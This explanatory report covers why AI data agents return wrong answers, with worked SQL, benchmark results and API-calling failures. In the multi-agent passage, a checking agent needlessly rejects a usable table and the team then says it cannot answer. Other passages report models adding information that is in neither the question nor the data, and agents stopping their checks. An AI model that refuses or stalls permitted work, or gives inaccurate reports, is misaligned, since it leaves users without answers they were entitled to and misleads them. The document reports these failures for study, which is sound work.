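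The test may be harder than real use in some ways, since few people would write "not undisciplined" for "Disciplined". The three general models also could not look up the stored values, although an agent could.

### How much would perfect schema knowledge help?

If misreading were the main obstacle, a model told exactly which tables and columns to use should get most questions right. *EviLink* (2026), a paper on schema linking, tests this with Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, on 80 tasks from Spider 2.0-Snow. For each task, the model wrote three candidate queries, ran them, revised them using the results, and chose an answer by vote.

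When given exactly the tables and columns used in a correct query, the model solved 34 of 80 tasks (42.5%). It solved 35 with the tables and columns chosen by the paper's own system, and between 25 and 33 with those chosen by seven other systems. The model therefore solved at most nine more tasks with a perfect selection than with the selections from those seven systems, and it still failed 46.

One limit of the test is that the "correct" tables and columns came from a single reference query per task, and a different correct query might need others. *EviLink* suggests this as a reason its own selection did slightly better, but the difference was one task and could easily be chance. Most Spider 2.0-Snow tasks have no public reference query, so the researchers had Claude Code reconstruct most of the missing ones from the official answers. A stronger model would probably also solve more of the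 tasks with the same information.

A model given a list of the correct columns may still not know what they contain, for example that the region code for the southwest isn't "SW" or that an order amount already includes the price. In the BEAVER tests, models still failed often even with much fuller information, including the correct joins and stored values.

Information about the schema helps most when its names are cryptic. In the SAP study, the knowledge graph added 14.2 points with cryptic names and 6.0 points with the original ones.

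### Which misreadings do models notice?

Models now recover from most invented names, because the database rejects the query and the error message shows what went wrong. In tests by Liu and colleagues, almost every query from Claude Opus 4.6 ran without an error.

A script can hide this kind of mistake, though. In one of Roig's tasks on a data file, Llama looked for a column called "age", but the column was named AGE_YRS. Its code tolerated missing columns, so the script reported an average age of 0.0 instead of failing. In most of its successful runs, Llama reread its output, flagged the average as impossible and checked the column names.

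Models notice misspelled values less reliably. An empty result or a count of 0 is a clue, but it can also be the right answer. On the six-question task, DeepSeek sometimes looked up the status codes after getting 0 but did not look up the location codes, which had caused the same problem. Some misspellings leave no clue. If someone asks for all customers except Ana and the query excludes "ana", the result includes Ana and looks normal.

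Models are least likely to notice when they have used a column with the wrong meaning, chosen the wrong one of several similar tables, or left out a filter on type. The query still runs and returns a plausible number, and rereading the schema does not help if the agent misunderstood it the first time. DeepSeek, for example, had seen both the order amount and the base price when it wrongly multiplied them.

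Newer models still make this kind of mistake. On Argo-Bench's question about location reports, most runs counted only the reports the warehouse had kept. The one correct run checked for gaps in the report numbers, so an agent can use the data to catch even this kind of misreading if it looks for evidence against its first interpretation.

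## Why do wrong joins and wrong totals go unnoticed?

An agent can choose the right tables and columns and still return a wrong total. The shop's shipped orders total 230, but an agent that joins orders to shipments and adds up the amounts gets 330. The mistake is hard to notice because the query runs, uses only tables and columns that exist, and returns a believable number.

### How a join counts an order twice

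The faulty query looks like a natural way to restrict a total to shipped orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders AS o
JOIN shipments AS s
    ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

Before adding anything up, the database matches each order to its shipments:

| order_id | amount | shipment_id |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 901 |
| 101 | 100 | 902 |
| 102 | 50 | 903 |
| 103 | 80 | 904 |

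The amounts in these four rows add up to 330. The join matches on the right column, but it returns one row per shipment instead of one row per order, and each row carries the amount for the whole order. Replacing the join with an EXISTS condition gives the correct total of 230, because the condition only checks that an order has a shipment and adds no rows.

Keeping the join and writing SUM(DISTINCT o.amount) corrects the total only if no two orders have the same amount, because it adds each different amount once. For the shop, it correctly gives 100 + 50 + 80 = 230. If order 103 had been for 100 instead of 80, the correct total would be 250, but the query would return 150. Counting orders with COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) is safer because order numbers never repeat in the orders table.

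Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* works through the same mistake for users of Looker, a business reporting tool. The three orders in its example have totals of $50.36, $24.12 and $50.36, which add up to $124.84. Joining them to a table of the items in each order raises the sum to $223.44. Adding only the distinct totals would give $74.48.

Looker avoids both errors by computing a large number from each order's primary key and adding it to the order's total. It sums the distinct results, then subtracts the sum of the distinct large numbers. If the shop's three orders had the large numbers 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the first sum would be 1,100 + 2,050 + 3,080 = 6,230, and subtracting 6,000 would leave 230. Two orders with equal amounts would still count separately. The method works only if an analyst has told Looker the correct primary key and how the tables relate.

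Some joins inflate two figures at once. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a report that combines revenue with units sold. The revenue table has one row per customer, sales channel and date, and the units table has one row per customer, product and date. Suppose a customer buys three products through two channels on one day. Joining on customer and date pairs each of the two revenue rows with each of the three unit rows, which makes six rows. The report then triples the customer's revenue for that day and doubles the units. Data engineers call this duplication a fan trap.

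### Four averages from three orders

Averages depend on the grain too. The shop's data supports at least four:

| Calculation | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | 230 ÷ 3 | 76.67 |
| Average of the customers' averages | (75 + 80) ÷ 2 | 77.50 |
| Average spending per customer | 230 ÷ 2 | 115.00 |
| Average over the joined rows | 330 ÷ 4 | 82.50 |

The first three are all legitimate answers to different questions. An agent goes wrong when it calculates one and reports it as another. In the Data Agent Benchmark, for example, an agent averaged the books' average ratings instead of all the individual ratings.

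The average of averages differs from the overall average because it ignores the size of each group. If group i has n orders with an average of x, the overall average is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i n_i \bar{x}_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

For the shop, that is (2 × 75 + 1 × 80) ÷ 3 = 76.67. The two calculations agree when every customer has placed the same number of orders, or when all the customers' averages are equal. Here they differ by less than one, so a reader is unlikely to suspect a mistake.

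The fourth average gives order 101 twice the weight of every other order because it went out in two parcels. If every order had gone out in two parcels, the joined total would have doubled, but the average would have been correct. Duplicated rows also leave the largest and smallest values unchanged, so someone who checks the faulty query by looking at the largest order will find the correct value, 100.

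### Why nothing warns the agent

The database checks only that a query is valid SQL and fits the schema, and the faulty query passes both checks. The schema shows that several shipments can belong to one order, but not whether a question is about orders or parcels. The same join correctly counts the parcels sent to each customer, which gives three for Ana and one for Ben.

Karayannidis argues that nobody can determine a table's grain, meaning what each row represents, from its columns. People have to decide it using their knowledge of the business. A program can compare the grain of the source tables with that of the intended result before anyone runs the query, but only if people have declared both.

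Small test databases often hide the problem. If every order had gone out in one parcel, both queries would have returned 230, and the faulty one would have passed any test on that data. It would have returned a wrong result once an order was split across parcels.

The wrong figure may also look reasonable. In the shop, 330 is 43% too high, which the owner would probably notice. In a company with thousands of orders of similar size, where one in twenty ships in two parcels, the total would be about 5% too high and could be mistaken for the result of a good month. Karayannidis points out that checking a total against another system may reveal the error months later, but not which join caused it.

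An agent may even read the duplicate rows and still add them up. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark that alters data to test how agents cope, includes a ledger of 40 records of range hoods. The researchers added a second record for one hood model, with the same barcode range but a launch quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was therefore 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was right. Claude Sonnet 5 read the ledger, summed the column and reported 1,176, which includes both. The duplicate was in the table itself rather than produced by a join. This single case does not show how often recent models make the mistake.

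Karayannidis (2026) argues in *Pipeline Denotational Design* that agents are good at writing code that runs but no better than engineers at noticing a wrong total. The argument is plausible, but the paper's comparison of agent-written pipelines was still in progress when it was published.

### Lost rows, merged groups and missing conditions

Joins can also remove rows. Suppose the shop has received order 104, for 100, but has not shipped it. The total of all orders is now 330. An agent that needlessly joins orders to shipments loses order 104, because it has no shipment, but counts order 101 twice. The two mistakes cancel out, and the agent returns 330. Once order 104 ships in a single parcel, the same query will return 430, though the correct total will still be 330.

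*Grain Theory* calls this kind of loss a chasm trap. Whether it happens depends on the data, since a join loses no rows if every row has a match. A schema check can therefore show where rows might disappear but not whether any do.

*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) gives an example from a database of schools and test scores. The generated query used an ordinary join, so it would have left out every school without scores. The correction was a left join, which keeps every row of the first table.

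A left join can still lose rows if a condition is in the wrong place. This query correctly counts each customer's orders above 90:

```sql
SELECT c.name, COUNT(o.order_id) AS large_orders
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN orders AS o
    ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
    AND o.amount > 90
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

The query returns 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. If the agent moves the condition on the amount into a WHERE clause after the join, the database applies it to the joined rows and drops Ben from the answer, because his only row has an amount of 80. Both versions contain the same tables, columns and condition.

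Leaving out a grouping column can merge groups that should stay separate. If a second customer called Ana places an order for 30, a query that groups revenue by name alone returns a single Ana with 180. Grouping by customer number as well keeps the two customers separate.

Most databases catch one form of this mistake. If a query groups by customer name but also asks for the order number, there is no single order number to show for Ana. According to jOOQ's *Functional Dependencies in SQL GROUP BY*, most databases reject such a query, but MySQL used to accept it and return an arbitrary value from the group. SQLite still accepts it, and its manual calls such columns "bare", as quoted in a reply to the SQLite forum thread *Can this simple query be optimized?* The result might show Ana's total of 150 beside order 102, which was worth only 50. No database rejects a query for leaving the column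 out altogether, as when someone asks for revenue by customer and month and the query groups only by customer.

Filters fail in similar ways. Suppose someone asks which customers have never placed an order above 90, and the correct answer is Ben. A query that looks for orders of 90 or less returns both Ben and Ana, because Ana has also placed an order for 50. The query checks each order separately, when it should check all of a customer's orders together.

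An agent can also leave out a filter. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a car dealership group's service revenue last month. The model chose the right month but never joined the dealer table. Its total included open repair orders, non-retail customers, unposted charges and inactive dealers. The group's definition of service revenue excludes all of these, but the model was given only the schema.

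### How common are these errors?

Pillai tested a recent model, Opus 4.8, on 100 questions about invented dealership data. When the model wrote queries from the schema alone, 95% of them ran. On 15 questions it worked at the wrong grain, for example by counting each line on a repair order as a separate order. On 12 it used a join that the benchmark's rules did not allow.

When the model also received written definitions of the business measures, grain errors fell to zero and join errors to five. The definitions included the correct expression for counting orders, so the model only had to copy it. The 15% figure probably underestimates grain errors overall, because the automatic check covered counts and averages of orders and would have missed an inflated sum.

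*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* shows which errors remain once a model has been given the schema. The study tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about a standard eight-table database of orders and suppliers. Its SAL system reads the current table and column names from the Oracle database and puts the relevant ones in the model's prompt. It then checks every column in the generated query against the database, corrects simple naming mistakes, and sends the others back to the model with a list of valid columns.

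| Outcome | No schema | With SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Query did not run | 488 | 13 |
| Query ran, wrong result | 1 | 174 |
| Query ran, correct result | 11 | 313 |

SAL reduced schema hallucinations (references to tables or columns that don't exist or that belong elsewhere) by an estimated 98.7% compared with a model that had no information about the database. The researchers extrapolated this figure from 50 of the 488 failed queries, 48 of which had this problem. A fixed, hand-written description of the schema gave almost the same accuracy as SAL, 62.0% against 62.6%, so most of the gain came from giving the model the table and column names.

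As the failures with error messages disappeared, silent errors rose from 1 to 174. The study gives no exact counts by type, but estimates from inspecting the output that 60% to 70% of these had the wrong aggregation scope, such as a missing grouping column. It attributes 15% to 20% to wrong joins and another 15% to 20% to missing or inverted filters. Accuracy was 96% on simple questions and 95% on medium ones, but 40.7% on complex ones, which often need calculations at several levels.

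The system then compared each result with the reference. If they differed, it told the model that its result was wrong and asked it to rewrite the query, with hints such as the expected number of rows. This fixed none of the 174 queries. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a stronger one might have corrected some of them. The study also used one database and questions written by its own team, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere.

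Stronger models show a more mixed pattern. Liu and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and labelled failures by hand. In a sample of 30 questions that some of these three models got right and others got wrong, the most common problem was faulty query logic (40%), which covers aggregation at the wrong level, joins with the wrong scope and faulty algorithms.

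All three models failed on another 30 questions. Wrong tables or columns appeared in 57% of these cases and wrong filters in 47%, and a case could count toward both. Seven of the 30 questions may themselves have been faulty. The samples are small, but they suggest that misreading the database still causes many of the hardest failures, while when one model succeeds and another fails, the difference is often in aggregation or joins.

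Most aggregation errors remain even when a system can draw on correct past queries. In *MEM-SQL*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores verified queries as whole templates, reusable parts, and links between business terms and columns. On 1,600 requests derived from 823 past queries, average accuracy across six models rose from 37.1% without any history to 50.0%.

Wang and colleagues compared the wrong answers of MEM-SQL with those of A-MEM, a general memory system that also had the past queries. Wrong tables accounted for 31.4% of A-MEM's wrong answers and 21.4% of MEM-SQL's. On requests based on BEAVER, the shares were 55.0% and 33.7%. Errors in aggregation or grouping were the most common type for both systems, with similar shares of 38.2% for A-MEM and 36.1% for MEM-SQL. With GPT-6 Luna, one of the newer models in the test, they made up 43.9% of MEM-SQL's wrong answers.

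These shares probably understate aggregation errors. A program gave each wrong answer only one label and checked for wrong tables first, so a query with both a wrong table and a wrong aggregation counted as a table error.

Past queries helped least when a request kept an old calculation but needed a new query around it. MEM-SQL got 14.8% of these requests right, and 45.2% of its errors on them were in aggregation. A calculation that is correct in one query can give a wrong total in another if the surrounding joins change the grain. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining aggregation errors to questions whose meaning was unclear even with the schema and the old queries.

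## What happens when the database does not say what the question means?

An agent can pick the right tables, join them correctly and still answer a different question from the one the person meant. The shop database shows two ways this can happen.

Some questions have several reasonable readings. If the shop's owner asks "Who is our best customer?", the answer is Ana by total spending (150 against 80) but Ben by average order (80 against 75). Only the owner knows which they meant, so the agent has to ask, or choose one and say which.

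Other questions have one right reading that the business has settled but never recorded in the data. Suppose the owner treats orders of 50 or less as samples and leaves them out of revenue. Revenue from shipped orders is then 180 instead of 230. The tables hold every number needed to calculate 180, but nothing in them would lead an agent to drop order 102. Asking the user may not help either, because the user might be a new employee who doesn't know the rule.

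Many company terms raise both problems. In an account of how its staff analyse data with Claude, Anthropic gives the example of counting active users. Someone has to decide which actions make a user active, whether fraudulent accounts count, and how far back to look.

### Asking the user

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can clear up an unclear request by asking about it. Twelve expert annotators made unambiguous tasks from LiveSQLBench unclear by replacing precise wording with vague phrases such as "elderly people", leaving out details such as the number of decimal places, and deleting definitions from the knowledge base that comes with each database. The full benchmark has 600 tasks, with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each.

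In one task, a user wants to know which museum artifacts "need urgent care". The intended answer ranks them by an Artifact Vulnerability Score, the product of two other quantities. The knowledge base defines those two quantities, but the annotators deleted the entry for the score. A model has to ask the user how to judge urgency, and then how to calculate the score. If its query passes the test, the user asks a follow-up question about the most urgent artifact.

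A language model plays the user. Such simulators tend to give away the reference query, so Huo and colleagues split the job into two steps. The simulator first decides whether a question from the model being tested concerns a labelled ambiguity, concerns another part of the reference query, or is improper, such as a request for the answer. It then writes a reply using the relevant fragment of the reference query. In a test with 2,100 questions, conventional simulators answered up to 67.4% of the improper ones when they should not have, while the two-step version answered as few as 2.7%. Human experts also played the user on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts had a correlation of 0.84 with their rates under the best two-step simulator, compared with 0.61 for the conventional version.

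The benchmark has two settings. In the conversation setting, the model receives the database documentation, may ask a limited number of questions, submits a query and gets one chance to correct it. In the agent setting, the model decides for itself when to read documentation, run queries, ask the user or submit, and each action uses up part of a budget. For a task with m ambiguities, the default limits are

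$$\text{questions} = m + 3, \qquad \text{budget} = 6 + 2m + 6$$

For a task with four ambiguities, the model can ask seven questions in the conversation setting and has a budget of 20 in the agent setting. It sees the follow-up only after solving the first question. The table gives the share of all 600 tasks for four of the seven models tested.

| Model | Conversation: first question | Conversation: both questions | Agent: first question | Agent: both questions |
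|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that follow-ups are harder than first questions, but most tasks had already failed at the first question. In the agent setting, GPT-5 solved the follow-up in about 58% of the tasks whose first question it had solved. Those were probably the easier tasks, so this comparison cannot show which kind of question is harder.

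GPT-5 came last of the seven models in the conversation setting and first in the agent setting. The researchers suspected that it asked poor questions, so they gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, and its success rate rose with either set. In the agent setting, 61% of the models' actions were asking the user a question or submitting a query, although both used more of their budget than looking up information.

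Questions that only read data were much harder than requests to change it. In the agent setting, GPT-5 solved the first question in 15.6% of analysis tasks and 58.4% of database management tasks. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants answers from data.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would very likely score higher. LiveSQLBench, the unambiguous version of these tasks, gives some idea of how much higher, and the best system in March 2026 solved 41.6% of it. Models have improved since then, but even a model that clarified every ambiguity could still write the wrong query.

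The simulated user is also more helpful than many real ones, because it always has the definition the model needs. Sometimes there is nobody to ask, and an agent that insists on an exact definition can then do worse than one that makes a sensible assumption. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in four model calls. In a team of agents, a checking agent rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that it could not determine the answer.

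### Finding a rule in company documents

Companies write down many of their rules, but often in documents that are not linked to the database. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a rule in such documents and apply it. Its 1,066 questions come from logs of real requests in one company's finance, treasury, personnel and other departments. A typical request is to compare revenue growth over two fiscal years for the top ten products, which depends on how the company defines its fiscal year and revenue. The researchers estimate that 96% of the questions need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema.

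For each question, experts wrote a reference query and short notes with the rules it needs. They then built a longer document that mixes those rules with other business material. Depending on the department, these documents average roughly 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, only a few pages.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored highest overall of the eight systems tested. Liao and colleagues also had experts write queries for a sample of 212 questions.

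| Given with the question and schema | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| The short notes | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Part of the difficulty is finding the rule. Replacing the document with the notes raised Claude Code's score by 5.5 points and the experts' score by almost 38 points, so the experts evidently also struggled to find what they needed in the document. The experts scored 33.5% without any material, which suggests that they already knew some of the rules.

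Claude Code failed on nearly four in five questions even when it was given the right rules. Experts scored 84%, so faulty reference queries are unlikely to explain most of those failures. The reference queries are long, averaging 389 tokens, and a short rule can affect several parts of a query.

Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong answers from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. In 54.6% of them, the main error was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or a value that did not exist in the database. Another 14.4% covered the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or part of the organization, and 10% aggregated the data incorrectly. On the 351 finance questions, the eight systems scored about 0.1% on average, even with the notes. The study covers only one company, and other companies' rules may be easier or harder to apply.

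### Finding a rule in past queries

Analysts apply unwritten rules whenever they write a query, so a company's log of past SQL can contain rules that its documents leave out. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) tested this on 107 questions that teams at Sikaria's company had asked about marketing, sales, product use and customer support. The questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts.

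One question was how much of the sales pipeline, meaning the value of potential deals, a conference had influenced. An agent with only the table definitions returned a figure 4.4 times too high. It counted each deal once for every person from the same customer, included deals that began before the conference, and counted people who registered but didn't attend. The marketing team knew to avoid all three mistakes, but no table recorded those rules. The first mistake is the same double counting that turned 230 into 330 in the shop, except that here counting each customer once was itself a business rule.

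For the test, Sikaria's team ran the correct SQL for each question on a frozen copy of the data and checked the result against a dashboard the business already trusted. Every run used the same questions and SQL tool, and only the information given to the agent changed. A program graded the answers. Counts had to match exactly, amounts had to be within half a percent, and a refusal counted as wrong.

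| Information given to the agent | All 107 questions | The 61 questions that need a join |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology | at most 44% | at most 18% |
| Metric definitions taken from analysts' past SQL | 83% | 82% |

A semantic view describes tables and measures for a query tool, and an ontology formally maps business concepts and how they relate. The hand-made versions took about 160 hours to build and scored near the bottom. All three setups that showed the agent past SQL queries scored between 70% and 83%.

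The form of a definition also mattered. The agent scored 84% when metrics were defined in SQL and 75% when the same metrics were defined in English, and the whole gap came from questions that needed a join. With an English rule such as "count each account once", the agent still has to work out how to do that across several tables, while the SQL version already includes the joins.

Sikaria appears to work for Atlan, which sells products that these results favour. An undated profile on me.sh lists Sikaria as Atlan's director of strategy, and Atlan's *Practitioner Takes* carries issues of the newsletter that published the test. Atlan's platform supplies AI agents with business definitions. One of its tools turns dashboards and past SQL into automated tests for agents, according to AI Engineer's *WTF Is the Context Layer?* (2026).

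A gain of 51 points on 107 questions is far too large to be chance, but the study's design may have helped produce it. The questions came from dashboards and from requests that analysts had handled, and the definitions came mainly from those analysts' queries. If the log contained the queries that had answered the same questions, the agent only had to find and reuse them. That would still be useful in a company where people repeatedly ask similar questions, but the gain would be weaker evidence of how the agent handles new ones. In MEM-SQL, where the requests were variations on past queries, access to the old queries added only about 13 points.

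### How a semantic layer stores a rule

A semantic layer keeps a rule in one place and applies it to every query that uses the term. For the shop, someone who knows how the owner calculates revenue could write a definition like this:

```yaml
metric: revenue
table: orders
one_row_per: order_id
calculation: SUM(amount)
conditions:
  - amount > 50
  - the order has at least one row in shipments
can_group_by:
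  - customers.name, linked through customer_id
```

The format is simplified, and each real product has its own. The definition names the table, its grain and the calculation. The conditions apply two business decisions, to leave out samples and to count only shipped orders. The last entry lists a permitted way to split the total and the link it requires.

When someone asks for revenue by customer, the agent requests the metric "revenue" grouped by customers.name. It does not write the calculation. The program that runs the semantic layer translates the request into SQL:

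```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c
    ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.amount > 50
  AND EXISTS (
      SELECT 1
      FROM shipments AS s
      WHERE s.order_id = o.order_id
  )
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

The result is 100 for Ana and 80 for Ben. The join to customers neither drops nor duplicates orders because each order has exactly one customer. If the owner later decides to count samples, deleting one line of the definition changes every later answer that uses it.

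Kaelio, which makes open-source software of this kind, argues that written documentation helps an agent find its way around a schema, but the agent must still write the SQL from scratch, including the joins and aggregation. A semantic layer does that work for the agent, but Kaelio reports that these layers are very hard to build and maintain.

The layer can only answer questions about defined metrics. If the owner asks for revenue net of refunds and no such metric exists, the agent has to refuse, write its own query, or use the nearest metric and risk an unnoticed error. An agent can also choose the wrong metric, for example when a company defines booked, billed and recognized revenue separately and the user doesn't say which one they mean. Anthropic adds that definitions go out of date as the business changes, and that an agent may fail to find the correct definition among many.

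In 2026, dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, repeated an earlier benchmark. Its *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* reports near-perfect results with the layer and a large improvement for agents that write SQL directly. The company also concedes that benchmarks, including its own, poorly predict how an agent performs in real use.

### Google's claim for QueryData

In April 2026, Google Cloud released a preview of QueryData, a tool that translates questions into queries for three of its database services. Kubik and Brook (2026), who both work for Google Cloud, claim "near-100% accuracy" for it in *QueryData helps agents turn natural language into queries*.

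As evidence, Kubik and Brook quote a director at Hughes Network Systems, a telecommunications company, who says that QueryData enables near-100% accuracy in production. They also cite Google Cloud's first place on the BIRD benchmark. They do not give the number of questions or explain how Hughes checked the answers. First place on BIRD does not imply near-100% accuracy, since the leading single-model score two months later was 80%.

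Developers using QueryData describe their tables and values and write templates that specify the exact SQL for particular types of question. They then test the tool on their own questions and revise the descriptions and templates until the results are good enough. An application that answers a limited range of questions might well get nearly all of them right this way, so the claim could be true there. For a question outside the templates, the answer depends on the model's own interpretation, as it would without them. QueryData can also ask the user to clarify, but only as a last resort.

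Kubik and Brook point out that a schema doesn't contain business logic. A company may define monthly active users as people who have posted at least once, while the database also records everyone who logged in. QueryData can apply that definition only after someone supplies it.

### Can agents discover a schema but not a rule?

The Data Agent Benchmark seems to contradict these results. Removing the database descriptions and hints changed the agents' accuracy by at most five points, while the best information in Sikaria's test added 51 points. One explanation is that agents can discover a schema by exploring the database, so describing it adds little, but they cannot discover a rule that nobody has written down.

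*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness on 42 questions from the Data Agent Benchmark. The model first studied the databases and 12 other questions and wrote notes. With notes about the schema, the agent spent fewer steps exploring, but its accuracy fell slightly.

Sourati and colleagues tested seven models on 1,514 tasks, with and without a semantic layer. Unlike the shop's, this layer only described the data and could not calculate anything. A language model had written it from the data itself, and it contained no rules that were missing from the data. The layer raised accuracy by 4.6 points among models that tended to give up early, but lowered it by 0.4 points among the strongest three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

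The strong models already examined the data themselves, but the description sometimes led them to stop. In runs where they stopped using tools, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Sourati and colleagues read 100 cases in which these models went from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving the description. It had misled them in only two cases, but in 25 they had stopped checking the data. For example, an agent told that a sales table lists a price for each product may use that column without opening the table, and so miss a second column of discounted prices.

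Discovery has limits, though, since it depends on the agent's tools and on readable names.

The Data Agent Benchmark provides little evidence for or against the second half of the explanation. Its example of outside knowledge, the rule on adjusted stock prices, is standard in finance, so a model can learn it in training, unlike a company's decision about which conference attendees count. The benchmark can therefore show that agents manage without a description of the tables, but not that they manage without private rules.

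This explanation seems incomplete. Patel and colleagues had the model write a second set of notes aimed at accuracy, which raised its score by 19 percentage points, or about eight of the 42 questions. The notes contained no business definitions, only general advice such as removing duplicate records before summing and testing whether identifiers match before joining. Much of what the agent lacked on this benchmark was careful working habits, though more than 60% of its failures without notes came from misreading the task, the data or the identifiers. That share is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the failures itself.

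On EntSQL, the agent failed on most questions even after experts gave it the rule. Rules seem to help most when they are supplied as SQL that the agent can reuse, as in Sikaria's test, or as a metric that a program calculates. Neither study tried the other's method, so it is unknown how much ready-made SQL would have helped with EntSQL's long finance queries.

An agent that is unsure what a column means can look at the values and correct itself, but it can't check a business rule this way. Both 180 and 230 are valid totals from the shop's orders, and no further query on those tables can show which one the owner calls revenue.

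## What changes when the task needs API calls or a multi-step pipeline?

With SQL, an agent describes the result it wants, and the database joins, filters and totals the data. With an API, the agent sees a list of functions and their parameters (the inputs each one takes) instead of a schema. It has to choose the functions, call them in the right order and pass values from one call to the next. It usually has to do the joins and totals in its own code too.

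The errors from SQL, such as counting order 101 twice, can therefore reappear in the script. API calls also bring errors of their own.

### How API calls go wrong

An agent may call a function or use a parameter that does not exist. Usually the API returns an error message and the agent can try again, but some APIs ignore parameters they don't recognize. If the agent asks for orders with "status=shipped" and the parameter is really called "state", such an API returns every order.

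The agent may also pass the wrong identifier from one call to the next. Suppose the shop's delivery company numbers its parcels from 101. If the agent sends order number 101 to a function that expects a parcel number, it gets a valid record for someone else's parcel. Foreign keys often show which identifiers match within one database, but an agent working across two companies' APIs may have only the parameter names and descriptions to go by.

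Units and time zones cause similar trouble. A payment service might return amounts in cents while the shop records them in dollars, so order 103 is 8,000 in one place and 80 in the other. When it is 11:30 pm on 31 January in New York, it is 4:30 am on 1 February in UTC, the international time standard. If the API reports times in UTC and the agent doesn't convert them, it counts a New York order placed at that time toward February's revenue.

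Many APIs also split long results into pages. Suppose the shop has grown to 240 orders of 10 each, and its API returns at most 100 orders per call. The correct total is 2,400, but an agent that makes only one call and adds up the amounts would report 1,000 and get no error message. A SQL SUM query avoids this problem because the database adds up all the rows before it returns the total.

A correct script keeps asking for pages until one comes back empty:

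```python
total = 0
page = 1
while True:
    orders = get_orders(page=page)
    if not orders:
        break
    total += sum(order["amount"] for order in orders)
    page += 1
```

The script reads pages of 100, 100 and 40 orders, finds the fourth page empty and stops with a total of 2,400. An agent that has fetched only the first page can sometimes tell that orders are missing, because the response may include the total number of orders or a link to the next page. Even without these, a count of exactly 100 suggests that there may be more.

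### Database questions turned into API tasks

To measure how well models use APIs, researchers have taken database questions with known answers and replaced the database with functions. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, did this with questions from 11 BIRD databases. They built three kinds of interface:

- Seven general functions, such as filter, sort and aggregate, which the model has to combine. A question about magnet schools, for example, takes two filter calls and a retrieval.
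- A larger set of specialized functions, about 49 per question, in which each option has its own function. "Select rows equal to" and "select rows greater than" are separate, for example.
- Ready-made functions that each do a whole calculation. The model has to find the right one among about 125 and fill in its parameters.

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 62 subject areas and more than 8,000 functions. Its evaluation reruns the agent's calls and checks whether the results contain the necessary data, so an agent can pass even if its calls differ from the reference. A language model then judges the final answer.

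The table shows the best completion rates. In the first results column, the model wrote all its calls in advance. In the other two, it saw each call's result before making the next.

| Interface | Elder and colleagues, calls written in advance | Elder and colleagues, agent | Naik and colleagues, agent with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General functions | 7% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Specialized functions | 16% | 17% | 51.0% |
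| Ready-made functions | 47% | 50% | 70.4% |

Elder and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, so much of the improvement probably comes from newer models. The questions and scoring also differ, which makes the comparison rough.

A long list of functions accounts for only part of the difficulty. When Elder and colleagues removed 90% of the ready-made functions but kept the right one, their best agent still completed only 71% of the tasks. When they replaced function and parameter names with meaningless ones, completion fell to nearly zero on the other two interfaces, the general and specialized functions, but only slightly on the ready-made functions, which had detailed descriptions.

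Naik and colleagues also recorded where GPT-5.5 went wrong. Each row shows the share of tasks that were still correct after that stage:

| Stage | General functions | Specialized functions | Ready-made functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the functions | 86.6% | 60.7% | 92.8% |
| Naming the parameters | 83.3% | 60.1% | 92.6% |
| Filling in the values | 64.1% | 58.8% | 81.8% |
| Giving the final answer | 50.0% | 51.0% | 70.4% |

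Most failures with specialized functions came from choosing the wrong function, while the largest loss with general functions came from wrong parameter values, such as the wrong column to filter on. Wrong parameter names were rare.

GPT-5.5 also lost 8 to 14 points at the last stage, after making the right calls. On the ready-made functions, 38% of these final errors came from misreading a response or using only part of it. The other 62% came from adding information that was in neither the question nor the response. Naik and colleagues suggest that models tend to cut long responses short. As with the paging error, the answer then leaves out data, but here the agent had already received it.

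Accuracy was lower when one call depended on another. On questions that needed a chain of calls, GPT-5.5 scored 52.4%. All the other models lost more than half their accuracy as the chains grew longer. Some questions also came with a rule that barred the agent from using a source it needed, so the correct reply was that it could not answer. GPT-5.5 got 4.9% of these right.

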